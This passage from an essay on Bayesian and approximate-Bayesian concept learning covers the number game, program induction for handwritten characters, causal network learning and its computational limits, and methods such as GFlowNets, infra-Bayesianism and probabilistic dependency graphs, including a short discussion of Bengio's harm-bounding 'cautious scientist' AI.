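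Tenenbaum's own model has 5,083 hypotheses, few enough for a computer to do the sums exactly. There are 33 mathematical sets, such as the primes, the squares and the multiples of small numbers, and 5,050 intervals, such as "16 to 23". Each group gets half of the prior probability. The intervals explain a different pattern in people's answers. After seeing 60, 52, 57 and 55, Tenenbaum's participants accepted nearby numbers but became doubtful around two or three steps beyond the range of the examples. "52 to 60" has nine members and "52 to 61" has ten, so four examples favour the smaller interval by a factor of only 1.5. Many intervals therefore remain plausible, and averaging over them makes the predicted acceptance fall gradually outside that range.

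Psychologists had often treated rules and similarity as separate mental systems, a division similar to the one between classical and exemplar theories of concepts. Tenenbaum argues that they are two extremes of a single process. To test this, he removed one ingredient of his model at a time and measured how well each version fitted people's ratings (R², where 1 is a perfect fit). The full model scored 0.91. A version without the size principle, which only counts the hypotheses that the new number shares with the examples, scored 0.74. It fits well after one example, but its predictions don't narrow as more examples arrive. A version that uses only the smallest set consistent with the examples scored 0.47, because it rules out the alternatives after too few examples.

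The same model fits the learning of words. In another of his experiments, people saw either one toy animal or three, with a label such as "blicket", and picked out the other blickets from 24 objects. After seeing three Dalmatians they chose only Dalmatians, but after seeing three assorted dogs they chose dogs of any breed. The full model scored 0.98. Its hypotheses formed a hierarchy, with Dalmatians inside dogs and dogs inside animals, so the learner was also using the relation "is a kind of".

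These fits are impressive, but they test only part of the theory. Tenenbaum built the word-learning hypotheses from participants' judgments of the objects' similarity, and took the two types of number hypothesis from an analysis of similarity judgments about the digits. The experiments therefore show that people shift their belief among hypotheses roughly as Bayes' rule requires, but not where the hypotheses come from.

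The size principle also depends on how the examples reach the learner. If the robot's owner holds up three tennis balls and calls each one a "ball", the robot can reason that a wider concept would probably have produced more varied examples. If the robot instead picks things off the floor and asks about each one, a "yes" is equally likely under every hypothesis that includes the object, so small sets get no advantage. To rule out a concept that is too wide, the robot then has to ask about objects that turn out not to be balls.

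### Keeping out silly concepts

Taken alone, the size principle would favour an absurd answer to the puzzle. The set that contains only 10, 30, 60 and 80 gives the examples a likelihood of (1/4)⁴, which is 39 times as high as the likelihood under "multiples of ten". The likelihood under "multiples of ten except 20 and 70" is also higher, by a factor of 2.4. Hardly anyone would guess either set, and only the prior can exclude them. Tenenbaum's model excludes them by simply leaving both out of its 5,083 hypotheses.

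An agent in an open-ended world can't rely on someone to list the sensible concepts in advance. A more general approach is to give the agent a small language for describing concepts and make long descriptions improbable. *A Rational Analysis of Rule-based Concept Learning* (Goodman, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2008) does this with logical rules. A grammar generates the rules at random, and a rule's prior is the probability that the grammar generates it.

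As a toy example, suppose the robot can test four features: round, bouncy, orange-coloured and edible. With probability 0.6 a rule is a single feature, each as likely as the others. With probability 0.2 it is two shorter rules joined by "and", and with probability 0.2 it is two joined by "or". The rule "round" then has a prior of 0.6 × 1/4 = 0.15. "Round and bouncy" has a prior of 0.2 × 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.0045, about 33 times lower. If half of the round things in the house bounce, each round, bouncy example doubles the odds in favour of the longer rule, by the size principle, so the longer rule becomes the more probable of the two after six examples.

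Goodman and colleagues compared their model with human judgments from several well-known experiments on category learning. The model agreed well with both the average answers and those of individual participants. Matching individuals is a harder test because an average can look graded even when each participant follows a sharp rule.

A language also lets the agent build concepts out of other concepts. Once the robot has learned "round and bouncy", it can store the rule under the name *ball* and use the name as a fifth feature. "Ball and orange-coloured" then has a prior of 0.2 × (0.6/5)² = 0.0029. Written with only the original four features, the same concept had a prior of about 0.00014. Learning *ball* has therefore made this concept about 21 times more probable before the robot sees any evidence for it.

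Richer languages can express relations. *Towards a universal language of concepts* (Parab, 2026) surveys a series of them. One, by Charles Kemp, contains "for all" and "there exists", so a rule can refer to every member of a group. The robot can then state once that every dog chases every ball, and apply this rule to dogs and balls it has never seen. The three-variable network of Kind, Bounce and Chase could not do this. Another language, for number words, has a grammar that breaks down "two hundred and forty-two" and defines each number by its relations to others, such as "successor" and "more than". A learner has to use relations like these because it could never collect examples of every number.

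Parab goes further and argues that programs could represent any concept, since a program can encode rules, graphs and grammars. This is probably true but not very informative, because if a language can express everything, the choice between concepts depends on the prior, and the prior depends on which terms are primitive. A concept that takes one symbol in one language may take fifty in another. Parab leaves open which concepts people start with and which they learn. Whether a learner could ever go beyond its starting language is a further problem.

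### Handwritten characters as programs

In the best-known demonstration of this approach, *Human-level concept learning through probabilistic program induction* (2015), Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum applied it to handwriting. They collected Omniglot, a dataset of 1,623 characters from 50 writing systems that includes the pen strokes as well as the finished images. Their system, Bayesian Program Learning (BPL), treats each character as a small program for drawing it.

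The system generates a new character in stages. It first draws at random how many strokes there will be and how many pieces each stroke will have. It then fills in the pieces from a library of basic pen movements, in which the choice of each movement depends on the one before. Finally it picks a relation that fixes where each stroke begins: at the start of an earlier stroke, at its end, somewhere along it, or independently. The result is a type, such as the letter A. To produce one written example, the program adds some unsteadiness to the pen, varies the position and size, and renders the ink as pixels. With ψ for the type, θ for the details of one example and I for its image, the probability of a type together with M examples of it is

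P(ψ) × P(θ₁ | ψ) P(I₁ | θ₁) × … × P(θ_M | ψ) P(I_M | θ_M)

To learn a concept, BPL works backwards from an image to the programs that could have drawn it. There are far too many programs to consider them all, so BPL quickly proposes some plausible ones, refines the best and keeps a short list. BPL is the most famous example of Bayesian concept learning, but it only approximates the exact posterior.

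In the main test, the learner saw one image of an unfamiliar character and had to find another example of it among 20 characters from the same alphabet. Random guessing would be wrong 95% of the time. Before the test, the systems trained on 30 other alphabets or, in a second round, on two different sets of only five alphabets.

| Learner | Errors, 30 alphabets | Errors, 5 alphabets |
|---|---|---|
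| BPL | 3.3% | 4.3% and 4.0% |
| People | 4.5% | |
| Siamese network (trained to compare pairs of images) | 8.0% | |
| BPL, with its knowledge of how copies of a character vary disrupted | 11.0% | |
| Convolutional network | 13.5% | 24.0% and 22.3% |
| BPL, restricted to one stroke per character | 14.0% | |
| Hierarchical deep model | 34.8% | |

The figure for people may understate their ability, which would make BPL look slightly better by comparison. Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum (2019) note in a later review, *The Omniglot challenge*, that the participants answered quickly and had no incentive to do well.

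BPL could also use its concepts for other tasks, which matters if understanding a concept involves more than classifying examples. Given one image of a character, it drew nine new examples, and judges who compared them with nine drawn by people identified the machine's set 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. When the task was to invent characters in the style of a foreign alphabet, judges were right 49% of the time. This rose to 59% when they watched films of the drawing, so the order and direction of BPL's strokes were not quite human.

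BPL's success supports combining Bayesian inference with a well-chosen representation, but it is hard to credit either one alone. BPL had a great deal of knowledge about pens built in, and it trained on recordings of strokes, while the rival networks were given only images. Restricting BPL to a single stroke more than quadrupled its errors, even though the inference stayed Bayesian.

By 2019 some networks had much lower error rates, but mostly on easier versions of the task. One type, the prototypical network, had an error rate of 4.0% when the 20 choices came from different alphabets and it had extra training characters. When Lake and colleagues ran it on the original task, its error rate was 13.7%, and with only five training alphabets it was about 30%. Another network reached 1.5% on choices within an alphabet, but with four times as many background characters and artificially distorted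 images. Lake and colleagues concluded that learning from scratch was the wrong goal, because people bring so much experience to a new alphabet. *Abstracted Gaussian Prototypes for True One-Shot Concept Learning* (2024) disputes this with a method that uses only the single image and no background training. The method generates convincing new characters, though its classification is good but "not excellent". Background knowledge evidently helps a lot in this domain, but a system can partly succeed without it.

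### Scoring a whole network

BPL's designers supplied the list of spatial relations that can hold within a character, but the robot has to find out which causal relations exist in the kitchen. It can do this with Bayes' rule, which applies to whole causal networks just as it does to sets of numbers.

*Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (Ambuehl, Bhui and Thysen, 2026) gives a small example. A learner considers two networks on the variables X, Y and Z equally likely. In one, X affects Y and Y affects Z. In the other, two of the variables separately cause the third. The learner knows all the probabilities within each network. A single observation, in which X is absent and Y and Z are present, raises the learner's belief in the second network from 0.5 to 0.68.

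Usually the learner doesn't know the numbers in the tables either. It then has to average over all the values they might have:

P(data | network) = Σ P(data | network, numbers) × P(numbers | network)

This average is the marginal likelihood, and it penalises needless complexity without an extra rule. Suppose the robot wants to know whether an object's bouncing affects whether the dog chases it. It watches ten objects that bounce and ten that lie still. A network without an arrow from Bounce to Chase has one unknown chance of a chase, while a network with the arrow has two, one for bouncing objects and one for still objects. If every value of each chance is equally probable at the start, a particular sequence of *n* trials with *k* chases has probability *k*!(*n* − *k*)!/(*n* + 1)!.

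If the dog chases five objects in each group, the data have a probability of 1 in 3,879,876 under the network without the arrow. Under the network with the arrow, the formula applies to each group separately, and the probability is (1/2,772)², or 1 in 7,683,984. So the simpler network is about twice as probable. The next table makes the same comparison for other results. Its middle column compares the networks with the unknown chances set to their best-fitting values.

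| Chases among bouncing / still objects | Best fit, arrow ÷ no arrow | Marginal likelihood, arrow ÷ no arrow |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 10 / 5 of 10 | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| 6 of 10 / 4 of 10 | 1.5 | 0.73 |
| 8 of 10 / 2 of 10 | 47 | 16 |

The network with the arrow can never fit worse, because its two chances can always be equal. A learner that went by best fit would therefore add arrows until no more were allowed. By marginal likelihood, a difference of eight to two easily justifies the arrow, but six to four is too small. As with the size principle, this is because a network with an extra parameter can produce more patterns of data, including a dog that chases only motionless things, and its probability is spread over all of them.

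Da Costa, Gavenčiak and colleagues (2024), in *Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents*, write the same quantity as a subtraction:

log P(data) = accuracy − complexity

Accuracy is how well the network fits the data on average under the posterior, and complexity is how far the learner's beliefs moved from the prior to the posterior. The complexity penalty therefore depends on the prior over the numbers. If the robot had started out expecting bouncing to have a strong effect, the arrow would have needed less evidence. People don't seem to start out treating every value as equally likely. According to Ambuehl and colleagues, several experiments suggest that people expect causes to work almost every time.

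After scoring the networks, the agent can act on the best one or average over all of them. In the six-to-four case, with equal priors, the arrow has a posterior probability of 0.42, so the best network is the one without it. Under that network, the probability of a chase after a bounce is 0.50. Averaging over both networks gives 0.54.

### Learning what kinds of relations to expect

A learner can learn its prior over networks instead of getting it from a designer. In a hierarchical Bayesian model, the learner treats each network as one sample from a family of networks and learns about the family too. A robot that has worked in several houses could learn that animals tend to react to moving things. In the next house, it would then need little evidence to add an arrow from an object's movement to an animal's reaction.

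Ambuehl and colleagues describe a model of this type, by Kemp and others, that learned from biomedical data. Its input was a list of items such as "lung cancer", "ammonia" and "fever", with statements about which of them cause or affect which, but no labels for what kind of thing each item was. The model sorted the items into categories that correspond to chemicals, diseases, symptoms and organisms, and found laws connecting the categories, such as that chemicals cause diseases. It inferred the concepts and the relations together, and each helped to identify the other. Items that enter into the same relations belong in one category, and the laws can be simple because they hold between whole categories.

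General knowledge of this kind can sometimes be easier to learn than particular knowledge, because every chemical in the data provides evidence about the law about chemicals, while only a few observations may provide evidence about asbestos. Noah Goodman and others call this the blessing of abstraction, and it may help explain how children learn so much from so few observations.

Kemp and Tenenbaum (2008), in *The discovery of structural form*, asked how a learner could discover the overall shape of a domain. Linnaeus saw that living things form a hierarchy, and Mendeleev that the chemical elements repeat in periods. Each was choosing a form as well as filling one in. Kemp and Tenenbaum's method considers eight forms, among them partitions into groups, chains, orders, rings, trees and grids. It scores every form F together with each particular structure S of that form:

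P(S, F | data) ∝ P(data | S) × P(S | F) × P(F)

The first factor is high when items close together in the structure have similar features. The second is zero if the structure doesn't have the right form, and otherwise falls as the structure gets bigger. Each structure also gets less probability if its form allows many structures. For example, a chain is a special case of a grid, but if the data fit a chain, the chain form scores higher than the grid form.

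A short rule defines each form by describing how to grow it. The rule for a chain replaces one link with two joined links and attaches the old neighbours at either end. The program starts with all the items in one group and keeps splitting groups by the form's rule as long as the score improves. It does this for all eight forms and compares the best-scoring structure from each. It chose a tree for data about animals and a chain running from liberal to conservative for the votes of US Supreme Court judges. It chose separate cliques for friendships among prisoners and an order for dominance in a troop of monkeys.

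The 2008 method can only choose among forms that the programmer supplies in advance. Lake, Lawrence and Tenenbaum later criticised this in *The Emergence of Organizing Structure in Conceptual Representation*, because a learner that discovers a ring this way already had the idea that everything might have exactly two neighbours. Their own model has no list of forms, only a prior that favours graphs with few links. It can still arrive at trees and rings, which suggests that a learner needs less initial knowledge than the 2008 method assumed.

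### Networks that observation can't separate

In the eight-to-two case, the robot's data justified an arrow between Bounce and Chase but did not show which way it should point. Perhaps the dog runs after things that bounce. Or perhaps the dog charges at things for its own reasons and knocks them about, which makes them bounce. If bouncing comes first, the network says that half of the objects bounce and that the dog chases 80% of those and 20% of the rest. If chasing comes first, the dog chases half of the objects, and 80% of those bounce and 20% of the rest do. Both networks give exactly the same joint probabilities:

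| | Chased | Not chased |
|---|---|---|
| Bounced | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Lay still | 0.1 | 0.4 |

A learner cannot tell from observation alone whether A causes B or B causes A, because any joint distribution of A and B can be written as P(A) × P(B | A) or as P(B) × P(A | B). A Bayesian learner can still favour one direction, but only because of its prior.

With three variables, observation can determine some causal directions. If X affects Y and Y affects Z, then X and Z are related, but once the learner knows Y, knowing X no longer helps predict Z. The same holds if Y causes both X and Z, or if Z affects Y and Y affects X, so observation can't distinguish these three networks. If X and Z are independent causes of Y, they are unrelated until the learner finds out Y. No other network on three variables produces this pattern, so observation can identify it. The 25 possible networks on three variables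 fall into 11 groups that observation can tell apart.

According to *Large-Sample Learning of Bayesian Networks is NP-Hard* (Chickering, Meek and Heckerman, 2012), reversing an arrow from X to Y gives an equivalent network exactly when X and Y have the same other causes. In the robot's first network, Kind points to Bounce and to Chase. Kind and Bounce have no other causes, so the robot can reverse the arrow between them. In the new network, bouncing determines what kind of thing an object is, and its kind determines whether the dog chases it. Kind now has a cause, Bounce, that Chase lacks, so the robot can't also reverse the arrow from Kind to Chase. Thus, even if the robot could see Kind directly, it could not learn from observation whether objects bounce because they are balls or count as balls because they bounce.

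To decide, the robot has to act. If it bounces objects itself and the dog chases 80% of them, bouncing causes chasing. If the dog chases only the usual 50%, bouncing doesn't cause chasing. Acting helps people too. In one experiment that Ambuehl and colleagues cite, participants who could intervene freely on three variables picked the right network out of two 87% of the time. If an agent only observes, exact inference can at best identify a group of networks, and any belief about direction within that group comes from the prior.

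### Too many networks

The second limit applies even to an agent that can experiment. *A003024*, an entry in the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, gives exact counts of the networks without cycles, in which no variable indirectly causes itself.

| Variables | Possible networks |
|---|---|
| 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 25 |
| 4 | 543 |
| 5 | 29,281 |
| 10 | 4,175,098,976,430,598,143 |

A computer that scored a billion networks a second would take about 132 years to get through the ten-variable case. The counts follow from the recurrence

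a(n) = Σ (−1)ᵏ⁺¹ × C(n, k) × 2^(k(n−k)) × a(n − k), summed over k from 1 to n, with a(0) = 1

Every such network has at least one variable with no incoming arrows. For each *k*, the formula counts the ways to choose *k* of these variables, include or omit an arrow from each of them to each of the other *n* − *k*, and form a network on the rest. The alternating signs correct for counting the same network more than once. For three variables, this gives 36 − 12 + 1 = 25.

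A search can be easy even when there are a huge number of candidates. There are more than three million ways to order ten cards, but anyone can sort them in a few seconds. Computer scientists call a method fast if the time it takes grows only as a power of the problem's size. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would also give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Nobody has found a fast method for an NP-hard problem or proved that there is none.

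In 1996 Chickering proved that finding the highest-scoring network is NP-hard under a widely used class of Bayesian scores, even when no variable has more than two direct causes. The proof used a contrived prior and a dataset with a single record, so more data might have made the problem easier. Chickering and colleagues later proved that finding the simplest network that can represent the true probability distribution is also NP-hard, even if the learner has that distribution itself, as though from unlimited data. The problem remains NP-hard if the learner can ask an oracle which variables are independent, or what any conditional probability is, and if no variable may have more than three direct causes.

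Some restricted problems are easy. A learner can find the best tree quickly, but not the best path, even though a path is only a tree without branches. Learning is also fast if the true network involves only the observed variables, its independences show up exactly in the data, and the learner knows a limit on the number of direct causes. It is also easy if the learner already knows an order in which causes come before effects and the distribution matches some network, possibly one with hidden variables.

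These are worst-case results, and a typical kitchen may be much easier to learn than the distributions in the proof. Chickering and colleagues construct their hard cases by generating data from a network with hidden variables and then asking for the simplest network on the visible variables alone. The hidden variables break the independence pattern that the first easy case needs, which is discouraging for an agent whose concepts are latent variables. Chickering and colleagues also doubt that the conditions for the easy cases often hold in practice. Most researchers therefore use heuristic searches, which improve a network one arrow at a time and may stop at one that isn't the best, or they approximate the posterior in some other way.

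## Which pseudo-Bayesian methods could represent concepts, and what does each give up?

To do exact inference, a learner must weigh more networks than any computer can process. Its hypothesis space must already contain the right concepts, or it isn't guaranteed to find them. It must also keep all its beliefs consistent with one another and know everything that follows from them. Each method in this section drops at least one of these requirements.

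Each pseudo-Bayesian method gives up some of the useful properties of exact conditioning. With exact conditioning, if the prior correctly describes how often each kind of world occurs, no other use of the same data gives better forecasts on average. The order in which evidence arrives doesn't affect the learner's final beliefs. And no set of bets that the learner considers individually fair can guarantee that it loses money overall.

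### Tempered and loss-based posteriors

The smallest change is to raise the likelihood to a power η below 1, called the learning rate. Statisticians call this tempering. With η = 0.5, the four examples in the number game favour "multiples of ten" over "even numbers" by 25 to 1 instead of 625 to 1. For the learner with three hypotheses, belief in "multiples of ten" is 0.775 instead of 0.940, and the probability that 55 belongs to the concept is 0.194 instead of 0.059. An ordinary Bayesian would hold exactly these beliefs after seeing two of the four examples, because tempering with η = 0.5 counts each example as half an example.

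Raising probabilities to a power below one makes sense when some of the evidence is repeated. Suppose two people each tell a robot that an object is a ball with probability 0.7. Richardson and Halpern (2020) point out in *Probabilistic Dependency Graphs* that multiplying the probabilities and normalizing, a standard way of combining beliefs, gives 0.85. That is right if the two people looked separately and the robot had no opinion of its own. If the second person was only repeating the first, the answer should still be 0.7, which is what raising each report to the power of one half gives. The robot can also use a different power for each source, for example to trust its camera more than hearsay.

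A loss-based posterior goes further and changes what counts as a bad fit. If someone mistakenly includes 31 in a list of multiples of ten, the size principle rules out "multiples of ten". A loss that adds a fixed penalty for each missed example keeps the concept possible. But if the loss counts only misses, the set of all numbers from 1 to 100 is never penalized, and smaller sets lose their advantage. The designer then has to add the size principle back explicitly.

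In both cases, as in exact inference, the concepts and relations come from the hypothesis space. Only the speed and direction of learning change. The learner gives up the guarantee of the best average forecasts under its own prior. Its 0.775 is a weight for making decisions, and the prior does not determine η.

### Variational approximation

Other methods aim for the exact posterior and accept something near it. In variational inference, the learner chooses a family of simple distributions and looks for the member *q* that comes closest to the posterior *p*. The usual measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

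D(*q* ‖ *p*) = Σ *q*(*h*) log(*q*(*h*) / *p*(*h*))

The divergence is zero when *q* and *p* are the same and positive otherwise. The learner can't compute it directly because *p* is unknown. But the learner can compute the average under *q* of log P(data, *h*) − log *q*(*h*), which always equals log P(data) minus the divergence. Changing *q* to raise this average therefore lowers the divergence.

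The most popular family treats every latent variable as independent of the rest, so *q* needs only thirty numbers for the thirty yes-or-no questions about the room. But *q* then can't represent relations between the variables, which can make the agent overconfident. Suppose someone tells the robot that the ball is in exactly one of two boxes, and the posterior gives each box a probability of one half. If *q* also gives each box one half, independently, it assigns a quarter to "both" and a quarter to "neither". The evidence has ruled out those two cases, so the divergence is infinite. The best *q* in this family is certain that the ball is in one particular box, and either box fits equally well.

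A richer family can keep the link, but it takes more computation. Even then, more computing time only brings the learner to the best member of the family, which may be some distance from the posterior. The learner computes a lower bound on log P(data), and the gap between the bound and the true value varies between networks. If structure learning compares networks by their bounds, the one with the highest bound may therefore not be the most probable.

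### Concepts proposed in words

A learner can also keep the shape of the posterior and shorten the list of hypotheses. Ellis (2023), in *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language*, applies this to the number game, with a language model to write the list. The model sees the example numbers and proposes concepts in English, such as "powers of two" or "numbers around 20". It then translates each proposal into a short program, and the computer runs the program on the numbers from 1 to 100 to find out which ones belong. With that set in hand, the system can apply Bayes' rule:

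P(*X* | *C*) = (1 − ε) × [1/|*C*| if *X* is in *C*, otherwise 0] + ε/100

The first part is the size principle. The second allows for an occasional number chosen at random, so a stray 31 no longer rules out a good hypothesis. This still follows ordinary probability. The system multiplies the likelihood by a prior over English phrases, rescales the results to add up to one, and averages over the list.

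Ellis compared the system's predictions with the average ratings of eight people. With 50 to 100 proposals and a prior tuned to human answers, it fitted them very closely. Tenenbaum's model needed more than 5,000 hypotheses. DreamCoder, a system that searches for programs in a special-purpose language, fitted less well even with 10,000. The fit was much worse when Ellis had the system write concepts in Python instead of English, even with a tuned prior. It was also much worse when the system proposed concepts without seeing the examples, because there are too many possible number concepts to guess blindly. GPT-4, asked directly whether each number belonged to the concept, gave answers quite unlike people's.

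Since 50 to 100 proposals reproduce the average of eight people, Ellis suggests that one person might need only a couple of dozen, which is at least a plausible number for someone to consider. The close fit is less impressive, however, because Ellis fitted the prior to human judgments, and also fitted a temperature on the posterior and a curve that converts probabilities into ratings. Ellis held back the judgments being predicted, so the system wasn't merely repeating them, but fitting a prior to people's answers doesn't explain why people have that prior.

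Hypotheses written in English can express many kinds of relations. Ellis's example is *valedictorian*, the person with the highest grades in a school. Its rule must compare each student with every other student at the same school, which a list of features can't do. Ellis also tested the approach on data from 1,596 people learning 112 logical concepts about coloured shapes, and reports that it captures how they generalise there too. Ellis deliberately left concepts that depend on perception, such as *dog*, to others.

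The weak point is the list of concepts that the language model proposes. A proper sampling method would correct for the model proposing some concepts more readily than others, but that requires the probability of each proposal, which wasn't available from the best models of the time. Ellis therefore removes duplicates and leaves the bias uncorrected. More seriously, a concept that the model never proposes gets no belief at all. If "multiples of ten" were missing from the three-hypothesis example, belief in "multiples of five" after four examples would be 0.975, and the learner would be almost sure that 55 belongs. A current language model would probably miss fewer concepts than the older ones in these experiments, but the learner still couldn't tell from its own probabilities that a concept was missing.

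### GFlowNets

Besides using a list of proposals, one can avoid scoring every structure by training a neural network to produce structures with the right frequencies. A generative flow network, or GFlowNet, builds an object *x* step by step and is trained to make the probability of producing *x* proportional to a given reward R(*x*). If *x* is a causal network and R(*x*) is its prior times its marginal likelihood, the GFlowNet draws samples from the posterior over networks.

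Suppose the dog chased eight of ten bouncing objects and two of ten still ones. The robot considers three networks on Bounce and Chase: no arrow, an arrow from Bounce to Chase, and an arrow from Chase to Bounce. If it starts with equal belief in each, their rewards are in the ratio 1 : 16 : 16. The GFlowNet starts from the empty network and either stops or adds an arrow. It should stop at once with probability 1/33 and add each arrow with probability 16/33. The GFlowNet therefore keeps both directions, whereas a search for the single best network would have to pick one arbitrarily.

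With more variables there are several routes to the same network, since the arrows can go in in any order. The usual training method handles this with a second set of probabilities, which describes how to take a finished object apart. For every path τ from the start to an object *x*, training tries to achieve the balance

Z × P_F(τ) = R(*x*) × P_B(τ | *x*)

where P_F is the probability of building along that path, P_B is the probability of dismantling *x* along it, and Z is the sum of all the rewards. In the small example Z is 33, and 33 × 16/33 = 16. The training loss is the average squared logarithm of the ratio between the two sides. Samiei, Shakerinava and colleagues (2026), in *Local Inconsistency Resolution*, propose dividing each term by the length of its path, and report that training then converges better.

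If the balance holds on every path, the samples come from the exact posterior. In practice the network never visits most paths, so whether the balance holds there depends on how well the network generalises. Generalisation is also the method's attraction, because a trained network can use regularities among structures to give sensible probabilities to ones it has never scored. The learner gives up knowing that it has found every plausible structure.

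That loss matters a great deal for a safe AI proposed by Yoshua Bengio, who helped develop GFlowNets. *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds* describes building it around a neural network that approximates a posterior. The argument starts from the problem of equivalent causal networks, where many explanations fit the data equally well. Ordinary training tends to settle on one of them, so it can be confidently wrong. An AI that kept track of all the plausible explanations could refuse any action that would do serious harm if one of them were true. If the true explanation were among them, this rule would block every action that would actually do serious harm.

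In symbols, the AI rejects action *a* in context *c* if it can find a hypothesis H for which

P(H, harm | *a*, *c*, D) > threshold

where D is all of its data. Suppose the robot is 97% sure that grapes are harmless to dogs and gives 3% to the theory that they are poisonous. With a threshold of 1%, it keeps the grapes to itself. (The 3% theory is right.) Bengio would treat *harm* itself in the same way. People would not label examples of harm, because an AI could fit the labels and miss the point. It would instead consider every plausible interpretation of the concept that human culture supports.

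Bengio sorts the possible errors into three types. Slightly wrong probabilities can be measured and corrected. Wrongly including a bad hypothesis only makes the AI too careful. The dangerous error is missing a good hypothesis, and sampling from the network will not reveal the omission, because the network almost never produces the missing hypothesis. Bengio proposes searching more widely than the network's probabilities suggest and making sure that the AI considers every theory people have written down. The AI would then miss only dangers that no human theory had predicted.

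The proposal gives more weight to uncertainty about concepts than most do, but it rests on two assumptions that are hard to check. The first is that the hypothesis space contains the true explanation, or one close enough. Bengio argues that a space of all programs contains at least the best theory a person could conceive. The second is that the AI doesn't divide its hypotheses too finely for the test to work. If it stores the poison theory as ten variants with a probability of 0.3% each, none of them passes the threshold, even though the grapes are just as dangerous. Adding up their probabilities would fix this, but the AI would then need to know which hypotheses are versions of the same idea.

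### Sets of distributions

A learner's predictions can come with a guarantee even if none of its hypotheses is true. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes hypotheses as experts whom the learner trusts to different degrees. If the prior gives one expert a weight of 1/100, the weighted average gives any sequence of data at least a hundredth of the probability that this expert gives it. The logarithm of the learner's probability is therefore at most log 100, or about 4.6, below the expert's, however long the sequence. But the known guarantees for actions require the truth to be in the prior. A learner that acts affects what evidence it sees, and may never try the action that would correct it.

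Infra-Bayesianism, a theory developed by the mathematician Vanessa Kosoy and others, tries to restore a guarantee by allowing less specific hypotheses. Instead of giving an exact probability for every outcome, a hypothesis can be a convex set of distributions, such as all those in which the dog chases a thrown ball at least 60% of the time, without specifying what affects whether it does. The agent then judges a plan by its worst expected result within the set. This suits concepts well, because a concept like *ball* is only a set of rough expectations. In related work that Kosoy cites, a hypothesis may return "don't know" for some cases. A concept of *human* could therefore leave uploaded minds unclassified and still be correct.

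Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, study a repeated game in which the learner picks an action and an adversary picks any distribution that the true hypothesis allows. They measure the learner's shortfall against someone who knows the true hypothesis but not the adversary's choices. In one special case, where each hypothesis is a set of linear equations linking actions to average outcomes, they give a fast algorithm whose total shortfall after *T* rounds grows roughly as √*T*, so the shortfall per round shrinks towards zero. The learner can do this well without identifying the whole hypothesis, because the adversary may never use some of the freedom it allows. However, they also show that several small generalisations of this case are NP-hard.

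Updating a set takes some care. If the agent conditions each distribution separately, it may want to abandon a plan halfway through that looked best at the start. Infra-Bayesianism prevents this by attaching two numbers to each distribution μ, a scale λ and an offset *b*, so that a plan with return *f* is worth λ × (the average of *f* under μ) + *b*. When the agent observes an event L, the update is

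(λμ, *b*) → (λμL, *b* + λμ((1 − L)*g*))

The first part keeps only the possibilities in which L happened, without scaling them up. The second adds the return *g* that the agent expected from the possibilities in which L didn't happen. A final step rescales the whole set. If the set has only one member, the result is Bayes' rule.

Because of the offset, what the robot plans for after an observation can depend on the return it would have got had it observed something else. Let the robot's set contain two members, "ball", under which a bounce has probability 0.9, and "orange", under which it has probability 0.1. Returns run from 0 to 1, and *f* is the return the robot expects under each member after seeing a bounce. If it would have got a return of 1 had the thing lain still, the value is 0.9*f* + 0.1 under "ball" and 0.1*f* + 0.9 under "orange". The value under "orange" can't fall below 0.9,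 so the worst case is nearly always "ball", and the robot plans for a ball. If it would have got 0 had the thing lain still, the values are 0.9*f* and 0.1*f*, the worst case is usually "orange", and the robot plans for an orange. This makes some sense, because the robot now does badly overall if the thing is an orange, so any return it can get in that case matters. But this agent, unlike an exact Bayesian, can't settle what it believes before considering what it wants.

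In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built the first working agent of this kind for simple decisions. In their main experiment, the agent chooses repeatedly between two levers, one of which gives a reward more often. In "risky" worlds, that lever also has a small chance of losing the agent 1,000 points. The infra-Bayesian agent does not assign a probability to whether the world is risky. The table gives results for agents that always choose what looks best at the time. Regret is the expected loss compared with the best policy for someone who knows which world they are in.

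| Worlds | Agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% risky | Infra-Bayesian | 4.0% | 9.6 |
| 99% risky | Bayesian, expects 99% risky | 4.0% | 9.6 |
| 99% risky | Bayesian, expects 1% risky | 65.0% | 609.6 |
| 1% risky | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% risky | Bayesian, expects 1% risky | 1.5% | 0.4 |

In dangerous worlds, the new agent does as well as a Bayesian with the right prior and avoids the disaster that a Bayesian with a terrible prior suffers. In safe worlds, its caution gives it about a hundred times as much regret. The experiment is weak evidence about missing hypotheses, though, because both agents had the true world in their hypothesis space. The losing Bayesian just started with a very bad estimate of how likely that world was.

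In a second experiment, the agent knows only that one lever pays between 30% and 70% of the time and the other between 40% and 80%, with the exact chances changing at every step. It picks the second lever and never switches, even if the first keeps paying better. Aryal and colleagues defend this because an adversary might be luring the agent. Their defense is reasonable, but the experiment also shows that when an agent's concepts are too vague, experience doesn't change its choices.

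### Beliefs that contradict each other

All the methods so far aim for consistent beliefs. Richardson and Halpern begin with a traveller, Grok, who has read that guns are probably illegal in the district she is visiting (probability 0.95) and gathers from the locals that "floomps" probably aren't (probability 0.1 of being illegal). Later she becomes fairly sure (0.92) that "floomp" is another word for gun. No probability distribution fits all three beliefs, because the second and third imply that guns are illegal with probability 0.1 × 0.92 + 0.9 × 0.08 = 0.164, not 0.95. In a Bayesian network, Grok would have to discard something before she could add the new belief. If the conflict arises because "gun" has two definitions, she might discard the wrong thing.

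A probabilistic dependency graph, or PDG, lets her keep everything. It attaches a probability table to each arrow, where a Bayesian network attaches one to each variable. Two arrows may lead to the same variable and disagree. Every arrow L also has a weight β for how far the agent trusts it. A candidate distribution μ over all the variables gets a score for how badly it clashes with the tables:

Inc(μ) = Σ β_L × (average divergence of μ from table L)

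The lowest score that any distribution can reach is the inconsistency of the whole graph, and the distribution that reaches it is the agent's best compromise. (A second term, which can have a very small weight, breaks ties in favour of distributions that match the arrows.)

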